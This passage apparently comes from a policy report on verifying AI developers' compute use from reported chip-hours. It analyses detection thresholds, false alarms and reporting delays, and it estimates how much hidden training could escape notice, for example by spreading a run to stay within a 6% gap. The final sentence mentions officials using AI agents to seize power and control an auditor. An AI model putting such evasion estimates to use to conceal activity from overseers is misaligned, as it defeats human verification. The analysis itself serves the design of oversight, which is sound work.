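These figures assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution and that the verifier wants a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection. If honest gaps averaged 4% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the verifier would raise an alarm for any gap above 6.3%. Hidden use of 3.6% of the fleet, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training, would then have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. If the standard deviation were two points, hidden use could be twice as large with the same chance of detection. A steady gap of 4% would therefore be less of a problem than one that varied between 1% and 7%.

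No developer appears to have published figures that a verifier could use to estimate this variation. A developer could also hide work from the beginning, so that the verifier mistook it for part of the normal gap.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false if violations are rare. Suppose ten reports in 1,000 hide enough AI use to be detected nine times out of ten. The verifier would catch about nine of them and also raise about ten false alarms among the 990 honest reports.

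### Data that arrive too late

A quarterly total does not show when a developer used its chips. The invented developer's unexplained 13 million chip-hours are enough to run half its fleet for eleven days. A hidden run that began on 1 January could finish by the 11th. If the accounts for January to March came out six weeks after the quarter ended, the verifier would see the first sign of the run in the middle of May, four months after the model was ready.

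Reports every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, would make such a burst easier to notice. The same run would take up 39% of one fortnight's chip-hours, and the developer would have to spread it over about three months to stay within 6%. But more frequent reports would also cause more false alarms. If 1% of reports raised a false alarm, five developers reporting quarterly would produce one every five years on average, and the same developers reporting fortnightly would produce more than one a year. The gaps may also vary more over shorter periods, since a single broken cluster would affect a larger share of the total.

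Internal use can also change a lot before a report appears. OpenAI's researchers were recently doubling their use of coding agents about once a month. If that continued through the quarter a report covers and the six weeks before its publication, their use on the day of publication would be about six times the average in the report.

Late evidence can still deter a company that expects to face regulators, customers and courts the following year. It would do much less to deter officials who used AI agents to help them seize power, because they might control the auditor by the time the report was due.
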